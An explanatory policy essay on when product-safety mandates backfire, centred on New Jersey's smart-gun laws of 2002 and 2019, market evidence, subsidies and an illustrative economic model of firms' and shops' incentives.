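# When Laws Requiring Safer Products Backfire, from Smart Guns to AI

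## What does it mean for a safety mandate to backfire?

In 2002 New Jersey passed a law to get "smart guns", handguns that only an authorised user can fire, into its shops. About three years after a smart gun first went on sale anywhere in the United States, the state's dealers would have to stop selling almost all other handguns. By 2025 no real market for smart guns had formed, and the law professors Blocher and Buccafusco judged in *Technologies of Violence* that the law had probably hindered the guns its sponsors wanted to promote.

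New Jersey's law is one of many that push a product towards a safer variant, a version with a feature that should prevent harm. A mandate is a legal duty to make, sell, stock or use the safer variant. Governments have imposed mandates on products such as car exhausts, medicine caps and medical needles, with mixed results, including some real successes. More recently, legislators have begun to apply the idea to artificial intelligence, through rules that allow developers to release a system only with safeguards, measures that lower the chance that it causes harm.

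### Why governments step in

Manufacturers often make products safer without being required to. Soda bottles used to explode at what Blocher and Buccafusco call surprisingly high rates, until manufacturers made them stronger, presumably because customers wanted safer bottles. A mandate is justified only if there is some reason to think manufacturers won't make such improvements on their own, or won't make them soon enough.

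One such reason is harm to people who had no part in the purchase, which economists call an externality. Thieves take more than a quarter of a million guns a year in the United States, and many are later used in crimes. A lock that made a stolen gun useless would protect strangers but bring little benefit to the owner who paid for it. Similarly, a driver who pays for an engine with cleaner exhaust breathes only a tiny share of the air it improves.

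Buyers also misjudge risks to themselves and their families, particularly when they have never used the safety feature in question. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), found that people who had never used a rearview camera valued the cameras far less than people who had, and it later required them in new cars and trucks. Blocher and Buccafusco interpret this as buyers not knowing what they were missing. But the drivers who already had cameras may have bought them because they cared more about seeing behind them. If so, the gap reflects differences in taste as much as ignorance, and the argument for overriding buyers' choices is weaker.

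A firm might spend millions of dollars and years developing and testing a new carbon monoxide detector, after which competitors can work out how it works, copy it and sell it for less. A firm that foresees this may never start. A patent deals with the copying by giving the inventor exclusive rights for twenty years, but it also lets the inventor charge more, so the safety feature reaches fewer people.

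Governments have gentler tools than mandates: research grants, prizes, tax credits, subsidies for buyers, and legal liability for the makers of dangerous goods. Taxpayers fund grants and subsidies, whereas firms and their customers bear the cost of a mandate, which may be part of its appeal to a legislature short of money.

A mandate can also encourage invention, because it guarantees customers. Owners of public swimming pools had little interest in wheelchair lifts before the Americans with Disabilities Act required them. The requirement created a market, and firms brought out new and often cheaper lifts. New Jersey's legislators wanted the same effect. Their *An Act concerning the sale of handguns* gives its purpose as "fostering the development of personalized handguns" ("personalized" is the legal term for smart). The outcome is odd because guaranteed customers ought to attract firms.

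### How the rules differ

Some mandates have an availability trigger, a clause that starts the duty only once a qualifying safer product exists or is on sale. New Jersey's law counted smart guns as available once one manufacturer had supplied one production model, not a prototype, to a dealer in New Jersey or any other state. Other mandates have a fixed deadline, which starts the duty on a set date whether or not the technology is ready. California's emission limits for medium-duty vehicles, for example, began with the 1998 model year.

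A government can set a deadline for something nobody yet knows how to build, so that firms must develop the technology. This is called technology-forcing. NHTSA did it in the 1990s with side-impact standards that led car makers to look for new ways to protect passengers. American air-pollution law also explicitly allows it. California is the only state that may write its own emission standards for new vehicles, and it needs a waiver from the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to enforce them. According to the National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006), the EPA may grant a waiver even if the technology does not exist yet, provided that there is, or appears to be, enough time to develop and apply it, taking cost into account.

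The rule's effect then depends heavily on the guess about lead time. If the deadline comes too soon, firms miss it or regulators postpone it, while a deadline that comes too late requires only what firms would have done anyway. Deadlines can also be uncertain. California requested its waiver for the medium-duty limits in October 1991 and received it in April 1998, with the model year well under way, so manufacturers spent more than six years unsure whether the state could enforce the rule. An availability trigger avoids the guesswork because it never requires a product that does not exist, but it lets one seller's decision start the countdown for everyone else.

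Mandates also vary in how they describe the safer variant. A performance standard sets a result and leaves the method open, as when NHTSA limits how sharply a driver's head may decelerate in a crash. A design standard names the feature or device, as in a rule that every car must have lights. The two can be hard to distinguish. In *Wood v. General Motors* (1988), a US court remarked that requiring a driver to be able to see in the dark is not very different from requiring lights. New Jersey's definition of a smart gun combines both kinds of standard. It requires that only an authorised or recognised user can fire the gun, and it accepts any method from fingerprint readers to radio tags. But the technology must be part of the gun's original manufacture, which excludes locks that the owner adds later.

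A duty to stock is milder because shops must offer the safer variant but may keep selling the ordinary one. New Jersey switched to this approach with *An Act concerning personalized handguns* (2019), which requires each licensed dealer to offer at least one approved smart gun within 60 days of the first one joining a state list. The new law still has an availability trigger, but the duty it triggers is much lighter. California's zero-emission vehicle rule falls between a duty to stock and a ban, since only a set percentage of each manufacturer's fleet must qualify. The duty can also fall on buyers. Air-quality officials in the Los Angeles area ordered operators of vehicle fleets to buy cleaner models, and the US Supreme Court held in 2004 that such an order to buyers was as much a "standard" as an order to manufacturers.

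Most of these rules don't apply to products people already own. Exempting products already approved or in use from a new requirement is called grandfathering. The vehicle standards that the National Research Council describes cover only newly manufactured vehicles, and New Jersey's ban would have applied to sales by dealers, not to guns people already owned. Grandfathering is attractive because refitting millions of products is expensive and their owners vote. But it gives old products an advantage over new ones, even when the old ones are more dangerous.

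*Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers* (1983), published in the policy magazine *Regulation*, is an early and sweeping statement of the worry. It contrasted efforts to reduce "old" risks, such as driving and coal mining, with efforts to keep out "new" ones, such as nuclear power and artificial food additives, and argued that federal safety regulation obstructs innovation and often aggravates the hazards it targets. How often this happens has to be determined from evidence, case by case.

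### Five different outcomes

People mean different things when they say a safety law backfired. Development may slow, because firms put less money into the safer variant or abandon it. Adoption of an existing variant may slow, because shops do not stock it or customers do not want it. Buyers may keep older products longer, because the new ones cost more or work less well. People may take less care once they feel protected and so lose part of the safety gain, an effect known as behavioural offset. Finally, total harm may rise, with more people hurt than if the law had never passed.

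A law is harmful on balance only if it increases total harm. It might do so by slowing development or adoption, keeping ageing products in use, or making users careless, but any of these can happen under a law that still reduces total harm.

Suppose a town has 1,000 households with one gas heater each. Suppose also that ordinary heaters cause 10 injuries a year per thousand, and a safer variant causes 4. With no law, 300 households choose the safer variant. The town can then expect 7.0 injuries a year from the 700 ordinary heaters and 1.2 from the 300 safer ones, or 8.2 in all.

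Now suppose the town bans the sale of new ordinary heaters. The safer ones cost more, so many households keep their old heaters, and only 400 end up with a safer one. The old heaters cause 6.0 injuries and the safer ones 1.6, for a total of 7.6. That is fewer than the 8.2 without the ban, so the law helped even though many households kept older heaters. If people also grow careless around the safer heaters, and the injury rate for those heaters rises from 4 to 5 per thousand, the total is 8.0, which is still an improvement. But if people instead keep the old heaters so long that they deteriorate and cause 12 injuries per thousand, the total is 7.2 plus 1.6, or 8.8, and the law has increased injuries.

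A full count would also include any harm that the safety feature itself causes. Some gun buyers, for example, fear that a smart gun's battery will be dead when they need the gun. The count also has to cover many years, because the first models to meet a new standard may be scarce, expensive and unreliable, while most of the benefit arrives later, as older products wear out. The result may therefore be different after thirty years than after three.

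Critics say New Jersey's law held back the development and adoption of smart guns. Showing that it also led to more deaths would require estimating how many smart guns people would otherwise have bought and how many shootings those guns would have prevented. Both figures would be guesses, because smart guns have hardly been on sale.

### Compared with what?

Each of the five outcomes depends on a comparison with what would have happened without the law, which nobody has observed. In its guidance on analysing regulations, EPA (2017) calls this the baseline and defines it as the best assessment of how things would stand without the rule. A law backfires only if things turn out worse than they would have in the baseline, so a bad outcome alone is not enough.

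Blocher and Buccafusco call New Jersey's smart gun law a "catastrophic failure" as an incentive, but concede that it is hard to know how much of the trouble the law caused. They list several other causes. A smart gun from the start-up BioFire costs two to three times as much as a standard handgun. Many buyers doubt that the electronics will work in an emergency. Investors are wary of funding weapons, and of funding hardware in general. Each of these would have held the market back even without the law, so the fact that the market stayed small after 2002 does not prove that the law was to blame.

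Apparent successes also need to be compared with what would have happened without the mandate. If a safer product was already on its way, people will wrongly credit a mandate that took effect just before the product arrived.

The right baseline also depends on the decision being made. A mandate may do better than no law and still do worse than a mandate with a later date, a broader definition or a lighter duty. The comparison with no law matters most in a vote on repeal, but comparing possible rules is more useful when drafting the next statute.

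Researchers can estimate a baseline in a few ways, all imperfect. They can compare places that have the law with places that don't, which works well when the law affects only the places that have it. New Jersey's law could affect other states because a delivery to a dealer in any state could trigger the ban. A shop in California or Maryland that sold a smart gun could therefore change what New Jersey's dealers were allowed to sell. Researchers can also compare the years before and after a law, but they must rule out other changes over the same period. Or they can look at why particular firms and shops decided as they did. That evidence is the most direct, though a company that dislikes a law has an incentive to blame it for the failure of a product that would have failed anyway.

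## Did New Jersey's law keep smart guns off the market?

New Jersey's law probably did delay smart guns, mainly because it gave opponents nationwide a reason to stop the first sale. But it was not the only obstacle and perhaps not the largest. The gun makers Colt and Smith & Wesson had reportedly given up on smart guns two years before the law passed. The one smart gun that came close to reaching American shops while the original law stood turned out to be a poor product.

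### How a smart gun recognises its owner

An electronic smart gun needs a sensor to identify the person holding it, a processor to compare the reading with a stored record, and a lock that keeps the gun from firing until the two match. Designs differ mainly in the sensor.

The older designs use radio-frequency identification (RFID) tags, the technology in office entry badges. The owner wears a ring, wristband or watch containing a chip, and a receiver in the gun checks for the chip's signal at short range. In the 1990s Colt built the transmitter into a wristband and put the receiver and locking mechanism in the grip of a pistol. A tag works in the dark and with gloves on, but the gun detects the tag, not who is wearing it, so a thief who takes both can shoot.

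Grip sensors measure traits such as the size of the hand and the pattern of pressure as the finger squeezes the trigger. Lodestar, an American start-up, planned to combine grip sensors with RFID, then dropped both in favour of a fingerprint reader, a PIN code and a Bluetooth link. Fingerprint readers on guns work much like those on phones. Biofire, a start-up in Colorado, adds a camera that recognises the owner's face in three dimensions, so the owner can unlock the gun while wearing either gloves or a mask.

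Any of these sensors can wrongly reject the owner or accept a stranger. A stricter setting makes the first error more common and the second rarer. A rejection delays a phone user by a second or two, but a gun owner facing a burglar may not have that long. An executive of the National Shooting Sports Foundation (NSSF), the American gun industry's trade association, wrote in 2021 that there is "no room for a second attempt at a fingerprint match".

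### Thirty months or three years?

Accounts of the 2002 law differ on how long New Jersey's dealers would have had before the ban. The Trace, a newsroom that covers gun violence, gives 30 months from the first sale anywhere in the country. *Biofire Debuts Smart Gun* (2023), an article in the industry magazine SHOT Business, gives three years, and *Smart Guns in New Jersey*, a summary by the gun-safety organisation Giffords, gives two to three. The statute sets out a series of steps rather than a single period, and one of those steps could take up to six months.

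The New Jersey Legislature's 2002 act, *Chapter 130*, required the attorney general to report every six months on whether smart guns were available, meaning that "at least one manufacturer has delivered at least one production model" to a dealer in any state. If a report dated 15 January 2015 had found that they were, the attorney general would have ordered the State Police to draw up a list of approved smart guns on 1 January 2017, the first day of the 24th month after the report. The police would have had up to six months to finish the list. The ban would have begun on the first day of the sixth month after dealers received it, which would have been 1 July 2017 if the police finished at once and 1 January 2018 if they took the full six months.

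So the delay was between about 30 months and three years. The two-year figure marks the order to compile the list, when dealers could still sell whatever guns they chose. The countdown began with the attorney general's report, which could come up to six months after the first gun reached a shop.

A gun counted in the report only if it met the legal definition and the attorney general found it as reliable as the manufacturer's ordinary handguns, or as the industry's if the manufacturer had no reliability standard of its own. A dealer in another state could therefore receive a smart gun without necessarily triggering the ban. But nobody could be sure in advance which guns the attorney general would accept, and a dealer who broke the ban once it began would have committed a crime.

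The law exempted police officers and soldiers for their official weapons, along with some competitive shooters. The legislature left a later commission to decide whether smart guns were good enough for the police. That was prudent, but sceptics could ask why the state proposed to require householders to use a technology that it had not yet judged fit for its own officers.

### The iP1 and the two shops

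In 2014 the German company Armatix tried to sell a smart gun in American shops. Its iP1 was a .22-calibre pistol that worked with a watch containing a radio chip. Two shops agreed to carry it.

One of the two shops was the Oak Tree Gun Club in California. Blocher and Buccafusco report that gun-rights advocates filled social media with calls for a boycott and published the owner's personal details, and that the club quickly removed every mention of Armatix and denied ever having sold the gun. The owner of the other shop, in Maryland, received death threats. Other retailers then avoided the gun. The Maryland Handgun Roster Board, which approves handguns for sale in the state, reviews smart guns every year. In its *Status of Personalized Handgun Technology* (2026), the board reports that, as far as it knows, Armatix never sold the pistol in the United States.

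New Jersey's law did not bind either shop, but offering a smart gun for sale at either one could have started the state's countdown. The Trace reports that activists rallied to block products that would do so. This is the best evidence that the law did harm. Someone who merely disliked smart guns could have ignored one on a shelf in California, but someone who believed that the same gun would force conventional handguns out of New Jersey's shops had a reason to stop the California shop from stocking it.

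Some of the hostility would have existed without New Jersey's law. The National Rifle Association (NRA), the country's main gun-rights lobby, maintains that it doesn't object to smart guns themselves, but it has also argued that promoting them opens the door to a ban on every gun without the required technology. A gun owner who feared such a ban might oppose the first smart gun even if no state had passed a mandate. New Jersey made that fear much easier to spread by writing the ban into law.

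Late in 2014 New Jersey's acting attorney general decided that the iP1 did not meet the law's definition. The design did not restrict the pistol to an authorised user, because anyone could fire it when it was close enough to the watch. The finding is slightly at odds with the statute, which lists radio-frequency tagging first among the acceptable technologies. It meant that selling the iP1, the gun over which shops had been threatened, would not have changed what New Jersey's dealers could sell.

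The iP1 was also flawed, because magnets could defeat its lock. The Trace calls the gun "an unmitigated failure". A hacker first demonstrated the flaw publicly in 2017, so it can't explain why the shops backed out three years earlier. But it does mean the public lost less when they did. If the iP1 had gone on sale, buyers would have paid for a lock that a knowledgeable thief could defeat, and the discovery might have damaged the reputation of smart guns even without New Jersey's law.

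### From a ban to a duty to stock

Loretta Weinberg, who wrote the 2002 law with fellow legislator Richard Codey, meant it to overcome what she saw as the gun industry's resistance to smart guns. She compared it to the laws that put seat belts and airbags in cars. She came to accept that it was not working and campaigned for years to change it. In 2016 Governor Chris Christie vetoed a bill to replace the ban with a requirement that gun dealers stock smart guns. A similar bill, with fifteen sponsors, all Democrats, became law under his successor in July 2019.

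The New Jersey Legislature's *NJ S101* (2019) repealed the ban and gave a new seven-member commission the job of approving smart guns. It requires only that a smart gun be "reasonably resistant" to firing by anyone other than an authorised user, instead of impossible for anyone else to fire, as the old law required. A radio-tag design is more likely to pass the new test. The maker or other applicant pays for laboratory testing, and the commission must decide within 45 days of receiving the final test report.

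Once the commission approves a first model, dealers must stock an approved gun, display it where customers can see it, and post a sign explaining what it does. A dealer who sells the last one in stock has 21 days to order another. The first violation carries a fine of up to $500, and the third carries a six-month suspension of the dealer's licence. Legislators considered letting dealers with small inventories or low sales apply for an exemption but struck that clause from the final text.

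The new system started slowly. The governor had six months to appoint the commission's public members, but the commission didn't start meeting until 2022. It adopted its standards in June 2023, almost four years after the law passed. The standards require reliable recognition of the user and features to prevent accidental discharge or damage, according to the New Jersey Office of the Attorney General's *Commission establishes key benchmarks for personalized ‘smart’ handguns* (2023). Margot Hirsch, who heads a foundation that supports smart-gun development, complained that the commission was setting technical standards without any true experts, but its members included the inventor of a biometric gun lock.

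By then Biofire had begun taking orders, but it did not want its pistol on the list. "There is not a world where Biofire will be applying for inclusion," its founder and chief executive, Kai Kloepfer, told The Trace in 2023. He argued that imposing paperwork on gun shops would turn them against the technology. One pistol for each of New Jersey's more than 300 gun shops would come to about $450,000 at Biofire's starting retail price of $1,499, a useful sum for a start-up. Kloepfer turned down those sales, but he also had a practical reason to do so, because Biofire was years away from being able to supply shops.

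Despite Biofire's refusal, a campaign group could perhaps submit one of the company's pistols and pay for the tests, because the 2019 law lets "a manufacturer or other entity" apply. It is less clear whether the commission could approve a gun without any application. Weinberg told The Trace that she was unsure, and the attorney general's office did not answer the question.

New Jersey's list still appears to be empty. The state's description of the commission's work, the New Jersey Office of the Attorney General's *Personalized Handgun Authorization Commission (PHAC)*, lists the standards of June 2023 but names no approved model and says the commission is still "creating a process" for approving guns. Only the ban has been repealed, although SHOT Business and the Maryland Handgun Roster Board both describe the law itself as repealed. The provision for a list remains in the state's code, in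 the New Jersey Statutes' *Definitions relative to personalized handguns; roster* (2026), and dealers will have to stock a smart gun only once the commission approves one.

Biofire went ahead without New Jersey's approval. It had hoped to ship its first guns in the first half of 2024, and Maryland approved the pistol that December, over the objections of some board members. Massachusetts followed in February 2025, which made the Biofire Smart Gun the first of its kind on sale in all 50 states, as Cohen (2026) notes in a New York University law journal. That includes New Jersey, because the state's list determines only what shops must stock, not what customers may buy. Under the 2002 law, the first production pistol to reach a dealer in any state could have started the countdown to a ban. The 2019 change therefore removed an obstacle for Biofire, though the company still objects to the replacement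 rule.

The Maryland board counted three smart handguns on sale by June 2026:

| Gun | How it recognises the user | Price | Sold through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biofire Smart Gun | Fingerprint or face | From $1,499 | Maker's website |
| Lodestar LNK9 | Fingerprint, PIN code and Bluetooth | $994.99 | Maker's website |
| Free State Firearms Sentry | Radio tag in a ring | $1,895 to $3,495 | A few partner dealers |

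None of the three companies has disclosed its sales. The board believes few people own these guns, and it knows of no major manufacturer that plans to make one.

### Who gave up, and when

Blocher and Buccafusco's own dates only weakly support their argument that the backlash against New Jersey's law scared the established manufacturers away from smart guns.

Colt closed its wristband pistol programme in 2000, two years before New Jersey passed its law, and never returned to it. The company had spent more than half a million dollars of federal money on the pistol in the 1990s. The National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Department of Justice, considered the concept proven and planned to buy twenty prototypes for police academies to test. Smith & Wesson, which worked on a sensor that identifies people by their skin, also pulled out suddenly in 2000, according to Blocher and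 Buccafusco.

The date Smith & Wesson stopped is less certain than Colt's. Blocher and Buccafusco also describe the institute giving Smith & Wesson several million dollars for smart-gun research in the 2000s, which is hard to reconcile with an exit in 2000. If the company kept working for some years with government funding, the law might have affected its decision to stop. The law could have affected Colt's decision only if Colt anticipated it.

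The customer revolt also began before New Jersey passed its law. After Smith & Wesson made an agreement with the Clinton administration that included developing smart guns, the NRA said that the company "had run the white flag of surrender". Clinton left office in January 2001, nearly two years before New Jersey acted. According to Blocher and Buccafusco, Smith & Wesson and Colt both lost so many sales that they faced bankruptcy and ended up with new owners. Other manufacturers who saw this could have concluded that smart guns were bad for business even without New Jersey's law.

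Customers may already have feared mandates in 2000, and New Jersey's 2002 law may only have confirmed that fear. Legislators were clearly interested in smart guns before 2002, since Maryland's Responsible Gun Safety Act of 2000 ordered a state board to report on them every year. If the prospect of mandates in general drove manufacturers away, then New Jersey's law matters less, and not passing it would not have brought them back.

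Smaller developers gave up for reasons with little obvious connection to the law. iGun Technology, a Florida company, had a radio-tag shotgun by 1998 that passed its reliability tests, but it shelved the project by 2002. New Jersey's law covered only handguns, so a shotgun could not have triggered the ban. FN Manufacturing, the American arm of a Belgian gun maker, received more than $2 million in federal funding for a 9mm pistol that worked with a radio ring. The pistol fired hundreds of rounds without an error. FN stopped when the grant ended in 2006, which suggests that it did not expect enough sales to justify spending its own money. The law may have contributed to that expectation, as may the other factors that made smart guns hard to sell.

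Money for developing smart guns was scarce. Between 1997 and 2014 the Justice Department awarded a little over $12 million in smart-gun grants, spread across manufacturers, start-ups and universities. One company, Biofire, raised more than that in a single funding round in 2022, when it took in $14 million. The grants helped firms build prototypes, but turning a prototype into a gun that a factory can produce reliably takes several more rounds of design and testing, and the grants were too small to pay for much of that.

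Private investors did not fill the gap. Institutional policies restricting investment in weapons covered $74 billion of assets in 2012 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2018. The chairman of one group of early-stage investors said the group had turned down smart-gun companies because hardware is riskier than software, not because of politics. Venture investors also prefer start-ups that a large company might one day buy, and no large gun maker was interested. One investor called the technology "uninvestable". Blocher and Buccafusco quote this from the press release announcing Biofire's $14 million in funding, so it was no longer strictly true by then.

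The law could have made this last problem worse. If it discouraged Colt or Smith & Wesson from returning to smart guns, it also removed the companies most likely to buy a start-up, which were investors' best hope of a return. This indirect effect is plausible, but the investors Blocher and Buccafusco quote talk about weapons and hardware, and none mentions New Jersey.

### Did anyone want one?

The law could have prevented few sales if hardly anyone wanted a smart gun, but surveys of demand conflict sharply. In a 2013 poll by the NSSF, 14% of Americans said they would buy one, and 74% doubted that battery-powered systems were reliable. A Johns Hopkins University study published in 2016 found 59% willing to buy one, 23% undecided and 18% unwilling. The NSSF says the researchers are biased by a gun-control agenda, and the researchers say the NSSF is biased by its funding from manufacturers.

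The Hopkins study asked people whether they would choose a "childproof" handgun if they were buying a new one. Most Americans own no gun, and it is easy to say yes about a hypothetical purchase. About four in ten gun owners were willing, which is probably the better guide to the market. A later Hopkins survey, in 2019, found that most gun owners supported the sale of smart guns but were unlikely to buy one themselves. In that survey, 70% had doubts about whether the technology would work and 56% were concerned about the cost. The NSSF said these results confirmed its own findings.

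Even the low figure could support a business. Blocher and Buccafusco estimate that Americans spend about $10 billion a year on guns and ammunition, so 1% of the market would be worth $100 million. But people who express interest often don't buy. Blocher and Buccafusco cite electric cars as a case where opinion changed quickly. Interest rose from 31% of Americans in 2015 to 71% in 2020, though very few of those people had bought one.

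All three gun surveys also came after 2002. By then, according to SHOT Business, people closely associated smart guns with New Jersey's law. Some owners who told pollsters they distrusted the technology may have been thinking of the ban. The law could therefore have partly caused the weak demand in 2013, but there seems to be no comparable survey from before it passed.

The smart guns now on sale are still specialised products. The Biofire pistol weighs 2.6 pounds unloaded, while a Glock 19, a popular ordinary handgun, weighs 1.9 pounds with a loaded magazine, according to Cohen. The extra weight matters a good deal to the millions of Americans who carry a concealed handgun, though hardly at all for a gun kept in a bedside drawer. The Maryland board considers Biofire's and Lodestar's guns suitable for limited uses such as home defence but not for police work. A buyer who wants one gun for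 every purpose will still choose an ordinary one, whatever the law in New Jersey.

### How much of the delay was the law's doing?

People who disagree about nearly everything else concerning guns agree that the law stirred up opposition. Weinberg's view carries the most weight, because she had to concede that her own law had failed. Hirsch, who wants smart guns to succeed, also says that it didn't work. Biofire and the NRA agree, but both have other reasons to oppose mandates. Biofire depends on the goodwill of gun owners, and the NRA would presumably object even to a mandate that worked. Their combined testimony makes it very likely that the law did some harm, but is little help in estimating how much.

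The Maryland board notes that for years its annual reviews had almost nothing to record, and that notable progress began only around the time New Jersey repealed its ban. The board takes this as support for Biofire's claim that mandates slow the technology down. The timing fits only loosely. Maryland's reporting requirement dates from an act of 2000, and by the board's description the quiet years began then, before New Jersey passed its law. Biofire's pistol reached Maryland's approved list more than five years after the repeal. During those years the company raised its $14 million, which might have led to the same progress even if the ban had stayed.

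New Jersey's law did not apply to rifles and shotguns, yet The Trace reports that no smart gun of any kind came to market in the United States for nearly two decades. If the law had been the main obstacle, smart rifles and shotguns should have gone on sale during that time. The comparison is imperfect, because a parent who wants a gun within reach at night but safe from a child usually wants a handgun, and the market for smart shotguns may be too small to attract manufacturers. Still, it is evidence against the idea that smart guns were ready to sell and only New Jersey's law prevented it.

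Blocher and Buccafusco judge the law harshly, but they think it "just as likely" that a small group of determined buyers kept smart guns off the market. The two explanations overlap more than this suggests. The determined buyers existed before the 2002 law, as Smith & Wesson discovered, and would have disliked smart guns without it. But under the law, one sale in any shop in the country could stop gun owners in New Jersey from buying almost any other new handgun. That gave opponents a strong reason to picket even a shop on the other side of the continent.

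On this evidence, the law had little or nothing to do with Colt's exit but a good deal to do with how the two shops were treated in 2014. It may also have deterred companies from trying to build smart guns. The size of that effect is unknown, but it could be the law's largest. Without the law, Americans could probably have bought the iP1 in 2014, but it was a weak and flawed pistol that might have sold badly. They would not necessarily have had anything like the Biofire gun much sooner.

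### Paying people to buy smart guns

New Jersey had tried milder measures before 2002. It exempted trigger locks and gun safes from sales tax, gave buyers an instant $5 rebate on a lock bought with a gun, and set aside $1 million for smart-gun research, a fifth of what the federal government spent on it that year. The legislature listed all of these in the preamble to the 2002 law, which contained the ban, as proof of its commitment to gun safety.

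The duty to stock that replaced the ban is harder to assess, because it has never taken effect. It is milder than the ban but shares an awkward feature with it: the first company to win approval imposes a burden on every gun shop in the state. Weinberg says that nothing in the duty should stop anyone from doing research and development. Biofire's objection is about customers and shops, not research, and the duty gives a maker who needs dealers' goodwill a reason to stay off the list. The state evidently still likes the approach, since in 2022 it adopted a similar duty for guns that stamp an identifying code on each cartridge case, this time with a rebate for the buyer of 10% of the price, up to $30.

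Cohen argues for going further in that direction and giving tax breaks to people who buy smart guns, modelled on existing ones for safe storage devices. Gun owners worry about whether a smart gun will work in an emergency, whether they can carry it comfortably and what it costs. She reasons that each of these worries is a reason to fight a mandate that limits their choice. With a tax break, sceptics can still buy an ordinary gun, so the same worries reduce the number of people who claim it but probably don't stop the legislature from passing it.

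Cohen also thinks tax breaks are safer in court. Under the Supreme Court's reading of the Second Amendment, a state defending a mandate would have to show that it fits a historical tradition of American gun regulation. Cohen believes that a broad safe-storage law, with a smart gun as one of several ways to comply, could pass that test by analogy with old rules on storing gunpowder and firearms. But she prefers the tax break because she thinks the analogy is difficult to establish and a backlash is possible.

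A vote in Massachusetts offers a small test of her political argument. In July 2025 the state's Special Legislative Commission on Emerging Firearm Technology (2025) voted ten to two, with one abstention, to recommend a five-year sales-tax exemption for smart guns. The NSSF's appointee voted in favour, as did both members chosen by the legislature's minority leaders. All three voted against the commission's other main proposal, to require cartridge-stamping technology on newly registered semi-automatic handguns. The vote was only advisory, and a commission of thirteen people can't show how angry customers would react. But the industry's representative accepted a subsidy for a safer gun at the same meeting where he rejected a mandate for a different technology.

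The exemption would be easy to accept partly because it is so small. Massachusetts charges 6.25% sales tax, or about $94 on a Biofire pistol. An ordinary handgun costs $400 to $800 by Cohen's figures, so the smart gun costs roughly $700 to $1,100 more, and the exemption would cover about a tenth of the difference. Kloepfer told the commission that a smart gun costs four times as much to manufacture as an ordinary one. A tax break big enough to close that gap would cost the state far more per gun, and might not pass by ten votes to two.

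Unlike a ban on ordinary guns, subsidies might also attract people who would otherwise have no gun, and the public health researcher Daniel Webster has warned that smart guns could increase deaths in this way. A smart gun can keep a child or a thief from firing it, but its owner can still shoot himself or someone else. The Massachusetts commission considered a second version of the exemption, only for buyers who traded in an ordinary gun, which would partly address this concern. It passed more narrowly, by seven votes to five, and this time the gun industry's appointee voted against it.

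## Why would anyone hold back a product that the law is about to require?

Under New Jersey's 2002 law, as Blocher and Buccafusco point out, the technology in the first approved smart gun would have been the only legal choice for new handguns until competitors caught up or paid for licences. That gave companies a reason to race to sell one first. But a company that already sold ordinary guns would have lost most of those sales in the state, and shops and gun owners also stood to lose. The following example uses invented figures to show when such losses outweigh the gain from being first.

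### The firm's decision

Suppose a law has an availability trigger and a firm has a safer variant ready to sell. Let v be the profit from selling it to people who choose it freely, and q the chance that the launch starts the mandate. If the mandate starts, the firm earns an extra profit s from a market where only the safer variant is on sale, but loses c, its previous profit on ordinary products. The launch is worth v + q(s − c) on average, and the firm goes ahead if that is above zero.

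The first case is an incumbent, a firm that already sells the ordinary product. If v is $5 million, s is $60 million, c is $100 million and q is 0.8, the launch is worth 5 + 0.8 × (60 − 100), or −$27 million, so the incumbent waits. In this example the law prevents the sale it was meant to encourage, because without it q would be zero, the launch would be worth $5 million, and the firm would go ahead.

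An entrant, a newcomer that sells only the safer variant, has no ordinary sales to lose, so c is zero. Launching is worth 5 + 0.8 × 60, or 53, and the entrant goes ahead. The law may even be the reason the product exists. If the product cost 20 to develop, no entrant would develop it for voluntary sales worth 5, but many would for 53.

The incumbent's calculation assumes that there will be no mandate if it waits. But if a rival is about to launch anyway, with the same 0.8 chance of starting the mandate, an incumbent that stays out loses 80 on average. If it launches too, and the two firms split the converted market so that s falls to 30, it loses 51, which is better by 29. Holding back is therefore the better choice only if the incumbent expects everyone else to hold back too.

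### Shops that can say no

The entrant gets its 53 only if it can reach customers. Suppose it needs a chain of shops that mostly sells ordinary products. The chain would earn 1 from stocking the safer variant, but a mandate would cost it 10 in profits on ordinary products and add only 4 in profits on safer ones. Stocking the variant is therefore worth 1 + 0.8 × (4 − 10) = −3.8 to the chain, so it refuses.

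The entrant could pay the chain 4 to change its mind and still keep 49, so on these figures a single chain's fear of the mandate is a weak obstacle. It is a stronger obstacle if the entrant is short of cash, because 48 of its 53 arrives only after the mandate starts. A start-up with only the 5 from early sales could compensate one reluctant chain, but not two at 4 each.

Customers can make the obstacle much larger by threatening a boycott. If a boycott would cost the chain 60, the entrant would have to pay it almost 64, more than the whole launch is worth. Boycotts also work on shops that the mandate would never cover, like the ones in California and Maryland that backed away from the Armatix pistol. An entrant can avoid the shops by selling directly to the public, as Biofire does, but then it has to build a retail business as well as a product.

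### Opponents who don't mind the product

Suppose a customer doesn't object to the safer variant but would never buy it, and would pay $2,000 to keep the ordinary version on sale. If no law ties a ban to the safer variant's first sale, that variant can be on sale for years without harming this customer. If the first sale has a 0.8 chance of triggering a ban on the ordinary version, it gives the customer an average loss of $1,600. The customer then has a reason to call the shop to complain, or to shop elsewhere.

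The National Rifle Association's stated position fits this pattern. Blocher and Buccafusco note that opponents could also present the higher price of a patented gun as a restriction on who could own one.

Opponents of an ordinary law have to win a vote to repeal it. When a law is triggered by a product's first sale, opponents have an easier way to stop it, because they need only frighten off the few firms and shops that might make that sale. A few angry people can do that, so it matters less that most opponents leave the work to others.

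Supporters have the opposite incentive, and their task should be easier. In New Jersey, they needed only one willing dealer, while opponents had to deter all of them. Opponents probably succeeded because few companies had a smart gun to sell, and a dealer who stocked one could expect only a handful of sales in return for the trouble.

### The ratchet effect

Economists studied a similar problem in centrally planned economies, where planners raised a factory's targets after a good year. This is called the ratchet principle, after the tool that turns in only one direction. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) models a manager who earns a higher reward by producing more now but then faces a harder target later.

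In *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (1983), Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole explained why a planner who understands the problem may still be unable to avoid it. In their model, a factory is either productive or unproductive, and only its managers know which. The planner pays a fixed sum plus a bonus for each unit. To keep an unproductive factory running, the planner must pay enough for it to break even, and the same terms give a productive factory a surplus. But if a productive factory produces a lot in the first period, the planner learns that it is productive and can take away most of the surplus by offering worse terms in the second. Its managers may therefore produce less so that the factory looks unproductive. To get them to reveal that it is productive, the planner may have to offer a bigger first-period bonus than would otherwise be sensible.

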